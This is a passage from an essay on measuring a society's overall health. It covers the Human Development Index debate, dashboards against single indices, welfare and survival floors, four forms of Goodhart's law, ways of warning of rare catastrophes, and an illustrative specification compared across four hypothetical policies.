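UNDP has since lowered the minimum income to $100, which makes such extreme results less likely. By the same formula, a year of life in Benin in 2023 was worth about $340, or 9% of average income. In a country with an average income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 82, a year of life would be worth about $6,200, or 10% of average income.

Economists disagree about how much this matters. Ravallion, then at the World Bank, accepted that rich people spend more to live longer, but questioned how far a measure of human development should build in that inequality. He found that the value placed on an extra year of life differed by a factor of more than 17,000 between the richest and poorest countries, although their incomes differed by a factor of 460. The economist Sudhir Anand has objected that a year of life should count the same everywhere. The arithmetic mean meets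 this condition in one sense, because an extra year adds the same number of points to any country's score. *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* contrasts Anand's view with the intuition that the length of a life can't be valued separately from its quality.

Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the new index for UNDP, replied that money values are irrelevant to it and that it was wrong to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out that Rodríguez also criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. This point is fair, because changing the rule for combining scores means deciding on trade-offs, whether or not anyone converts them into dollars.

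However, a better formula is hard to find. Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, also found that the index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return, and argued that another way of combining the scores would largely avoid both problems. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, agreed that Ravallion's preferred alternatives have more sensible trade-offs, but found that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. Index designers therefore need to check both the trade-offs and the rankings.

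Another approach is to ask people about the trade-off directly. *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025) surveyed 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries. Both the average and the median answer implied that people would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. These answers are far more informative than a weight that nobody deliberately chose, but the survey did not include the poorest countries, where governments face the trade-off most often.

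All these calculations use national averages. UNDP also publishes a version of the HDI that lowers the score for each component according to how unequally it is distributed among people. Nepal's score for 2023 falls from 0.622 to 0.437, a loss of 30%. But the data for each component come from different sources, so even this version can't show whether the same people are ill, unschooled and poor. A government that wanted to guarantee every person a minimum would need one survey that covered every part of that minimum for each person.

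### One number or a dashboard

The economist Mahbub ul Haq created the HDI because he believed that only a single number could compete with national income for attention. Amartya Sen, who helped him, at first thought one number too crude, but later accepted that Haq had been right about its effect. In Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard's indicators to life* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that people treat GDP growth as "a real-time barometer of a society's health". It is hard to replace a single measure used in this way with 31 indicators.

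An index also produces an overall score when indicators move in opposite directions. If health improves and safety gets worse, a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall. As the UN expert group notes, the designers of an index have to state their weights, which other people can then dispute.

The case for a dashboard is that many single scores are useless or misleading. In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended that governments measure people's present well-being separately from whether it can last. It compared a combined measure to a gauge that added a car's speed to its remaining fuel, which would not help a driver who needs to know both. A single score for civilisational health would likewise combine present condition with capacity, so it could stay level while a society used up the reserves that kept it going.

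The newest UN work has not settled the dispute. The expert group recommended developing a few headline indicators to go with its dashboard, but its members could not agree on any. They described two possibilities. One adjusts household income for inequality. A simple version would use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everybody has the same income to 1 when one person has everything:

Adjusted income = income × (1 − Gini) / (1 − reference Gini)

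A country with an income of $20,000, a Gini coefficient of 0.45 and a reference value of 0.36 would score about $17,200. The other option would also deduct for health, the environment or any other part of life that fell short of a benchmark. Researchers have estimated how much people value a longer life, but not yet how much they value most of the other things.

Governments are divided too. In September, the United Nations (2026) published a paper that drew on more than 160 submissions. It reported that some favoured no headline number, others a few and others a single index. Talks resumed in November to negotiate a General Assembly resolution. Some countries already use their own dashboards. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 proposed indicators to its own data, and the United Kingdom tracks 59 indicators of well-being.

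For risk management, a dashboard is the better starting point, because a manager has to know which component is failing before choosing a remedy. Its political weakness is that a minister with 59 indicators can usually find one that is rising and publicise it. Floors reduce this problem, because falling below one counts as a breach regardless of the other indicators.

### Floors, time horizon and revision

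A country can stay above a floor set on a national average even while one group is in crisis. Life expectancy in a country of 100 million people would hardly change if a famine struck a province of one million. A floor can instead apply to the share of people above a minimum standard. But if the target is to get 95% of people above a poverty line, the cheapest way to meet it is to help those just below the line and neglect the poorest. Also reporting the average distance below the line makes this neglect harder to hide.

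The time horizon affects both how far ahead a measure extends and how soon its data are available. Statisticians publish GDP every quarter, while several of the UN dashboard's indicators arrive two to four years late. The data on violence by intimate partners cover nearly 80% of countries, but only for 2018. A society could decline for three years before its dashboard showed it. George Gray Molina of UNDP has pointed out that feelings of safety change from day to day and natural capital changes over decades, and that policy needs both. He admitted that nobody has worked out how to combine the two timescales.

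Any measure will also need revision. The UN expert group wants a permanent body of statisticians to refine its dashboard, partly because AI may change work and daily life so much that today's indicators stop being relevant. Britain changed its indicators after COVID-19 to pay more attention to inequality, including unpaid care. But every revision makes it harder to compare scores over time, and gives people in power a chance to improve their results by changing the definition.

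The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021 after outside investigators reported that Bank staff had altered data under pressure from senior management. The changes had moved China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition. Sensible precautions against such interference are to set revision dates in advance, publish the old and new versions side by side for several years, and give the work to people whom no government can dismiss for producing a bad result.

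### Four forms of Goodhart's law

An indicator may work well until somebody uses it as a target. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen.

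*Regressional* Goodhart comes from chance. An indicator reflects both the thing that matters and luck, so selecting the most extreme cases also selects for extreme luck. British authorities put speed cameras where there had recently been many serious collisions. Some of those places were dangerous and others had just had a bad few years, so collisions would have fallen at many of them without a camera. The government's 2005 evaluation attributed much of the fall at urban sites to this effect. If half of the variation between sites is luck, we should expect a site with ten more collisions than average to have only five more than average in the next period. Averaging over longer periods reduces the error.

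*Extremal* Goodhart happens when people push an indicator beyond the range in which it was reliable. Up to a point, planting more seedlings in a field produces a larger harvest. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, officials ordered farmers to plant at several times the normal density. The seedlings crowded one another out and many died. The link between economic output and ordinary people's incomes may likewise hold only while firms need workers.

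In *causal* Goodhart, an indicator is correlated with a good result but does not cause it. In 1986 California created a task force to promote self-esteem, partly because people with high self-esteem tended to do better at school and stay out of trouble. In a 2003 review, the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues found little evidence that raising self-esteem improved school results, and suggested that success often caused self-esteem. A government could make the same mistake with the UN dashboard's question on trust. A publicity campaign might persuade more people to say that others can be trusted without making anybody more trustworthy. The government would discover this if it first tried the policy in a few places and measured the result that matters.

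*Adversarial* Goodhart involves people who have their own reasons to raise the score. In the 2000s, England's hospitals had to treat and then admit or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were ready, because the clock started when they came through the door. Waiting times did fall, so the target did some good, but some of the waiting had only moved outside the hospital. Auditors can make such tricks riskier by checking results that nobody has announced as targets.

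A measure of civilisational health would be prone to all four problems. The last would probably be the worst, because governments that are losing public consent have the most to gain from a flattering score. Using several indicators for each component helps, since five unrelated figures are harder to fake than one.

### Warning of rare catastrophes

Indicators of present condition give little warning of rare catastrophes, even if nobody manipulates them. The two hypothetical worlds had identical scores despite their different risks of extinction, and real institutions can look healthy shortly before they fail. Northern Rock, a British bank, announced a large dividend increase in July 2007, and in September its customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings.

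History is also a weak guide. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the yearly chance were p, the chance of such a long run of peace would be:

(1 − p)^81

This is 44% when p is 1% and still 5% when p is 3.6%. The record is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but it is little help in distinguishing 1% from 0.01%.

Measuring a society's exposure to hazards is a modest improvement. NDTV Profit's *Human Development Stalls At Historic Low As Poorest Nations Fall Further Behind* (2026) describes UNDP's new Planetary Hazards Index, which covers extreme heat and humidity, drought, extreme rainfall, flooding, tropical cyclones and wildfires. These happen often enough to leave good records, so they are easier to measure than nuclear war. But exposure is only part of the problem, as the earthquakes in Haiti and Chile showed.

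Preparedness checklists try to cover the other half. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second for epidemic readiness. Both later had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than many lower-scoring countries. Some later research found that higher scores did predict fewer deaths after adjusting for age and unreported deaths, so the index may have had some value. Still, confirming that a country has a laboratory doesn't show whether its government will act on the laboratory's findings.

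A *stress test* gets closer, because it directly estimates capacity in a particular disaster. The tester specifies a shock, works out its effects step by step, and checks whether anything essential falls below a floor. In 2009 American regulators calculated how the country's 19 largest banks would cope with a deeper recession, and found that ten of them needed another $75 billion of capital between them. For a civilisation, the shock might be the loss of a tenth of the world's harvest or a month without electricity.

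Stress tests can miss dangers that their designers don't include. European regulators passed Ireland's two largest banks in July 2010, and by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Governments can also ignore the results. In 2016 British officials simulated an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Many of the weaknesses remained when Covid-19, caused by a different virus, arrived in 2020.

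*Near-miss records* help with events that are too rare to count. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs, with some protection from penalties. Investigators can then learn from thousands of incidents that killed nobody. A similar method gives a rough estimate of the risk from nuclear false alarms, such as the one in 1979 when a training programme made American computers show a massive Soviet attack:

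Yearly risk = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

If a serious false alarm happens once every ten years and each has a 1% chance of starting a war, the yearly risk is 0.1%. If the chance is 10%, the yearly risk is 1%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but the calculation shows what to investigate, and that the risk can be reduced by making false alarms rarer or by making each one less likely to start a war.

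The number of reported near misses is a bad target. An airline that punished its pilots for reporting mistakes would soon record fewer near misses, even if its flights were no safer. A rise in reports may mean that an activity has become more dangerous or that people have become more honest about it, so investigators need to read the reports as well as count them.

### A candidate specification

The following illustrative specification sets floors for survival, basic welfare and human influence, and counts growth only when all three are met. The numbers are invented, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

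| Choice | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Scope | Everyone alive, scored for the world and for each country, with deaths on a separate scale |
| Survival floor | A yearly risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse no higher than 0.01% |
| Welfare floor | At least 95% of people above a minimum in food, health, schooling and safety, all at once |
| Influence floor | At least 80% of adults able to help remove their rulers and to contest decisions that affect them |
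| Growth | Yearly rise in real income per person, counted only if every floor holds |
| Time horizon | Floors apply in every year of the next century; growth averages ten years |
| Revision | Every ten years, with the old version published alongside the new one |

Suppose that a world government has to choose between four policies with these expected results.

| | Yearly risk to survival | Above the welfare minimum | With influence | Growth |
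|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.005% | 96% | 85% | 2% |
| Policy B | 0.005% | 99% | 85% | 1.5% |
| Policy C | 0.005% | 99% | 60% | 9% |
| Policy D | 0.02% | 99% | 90% | 5% |

Policy C would rank first on a growth-centred measure, but it fails the specification because too many people would lose their influence. Policy D fails because it is too dangerous. Policy A then ranks above Policy B because it brings faster growth. But Policy B would lift another 240 million people above the welfare minimum in a world of 8 billion, and many people would gladly accept slightly slower growth for that. Growth could also go to people who are already rich. Raising the welfare minimum as the world becomes richer would help, as would measuring growth in median income instead of average income.

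A more immediate difficulty is that the present world would almost certainly fall short of the 95% floor. Down To Earth reports that UNDP counts 1.2 billion people in acute multidimensional poverty in the 108 countries it covers, nearly 19% of their population, though UNDP's minimum isn't identical to the one in the illustration. While the world is below that floor, growth would earn no credit of its own, even though poor countries would need it to reach the floor. When every available policy breaches a floor, officials also need a way to compare a shortfall in welfare with one in survival. This brings back the weighing that floors are supposed to avoid, and it requires the kind of public decision described in the previous section.

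Statisticians could measure the growth and most of the welfare in this specification today, if governments paid for better surveys. They can't yet measure the survival floor. The forecasters in Clancy's study disagreed so widely about engineered viruses that credible estimates could easily fall both above and below 0.01%. Until estimates improve, a government could set minimums for things it can check, such as months of stored food and stress test results. These would be evidence of safety, and Goodhart's law would apply to them too.

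The influence floor is only partly measurable. Researchers can record whether elections are free and whether citizens have a right of appeal, but no country regularly tests whether its officials catch errors in the automated decisions they approve. Nobody can reliably measure how far people's wishes are their own.

When officials can't measure whether a floor holds, a workable compromise is to report the result as unknown and require anyone proposing a policy that could plausibly affect survival or influence to show that it would not make either worse. Assuming a breach would mean that growth never counted, while assuming that the floor held would let officials pursue growth without any protection for survival or influence.
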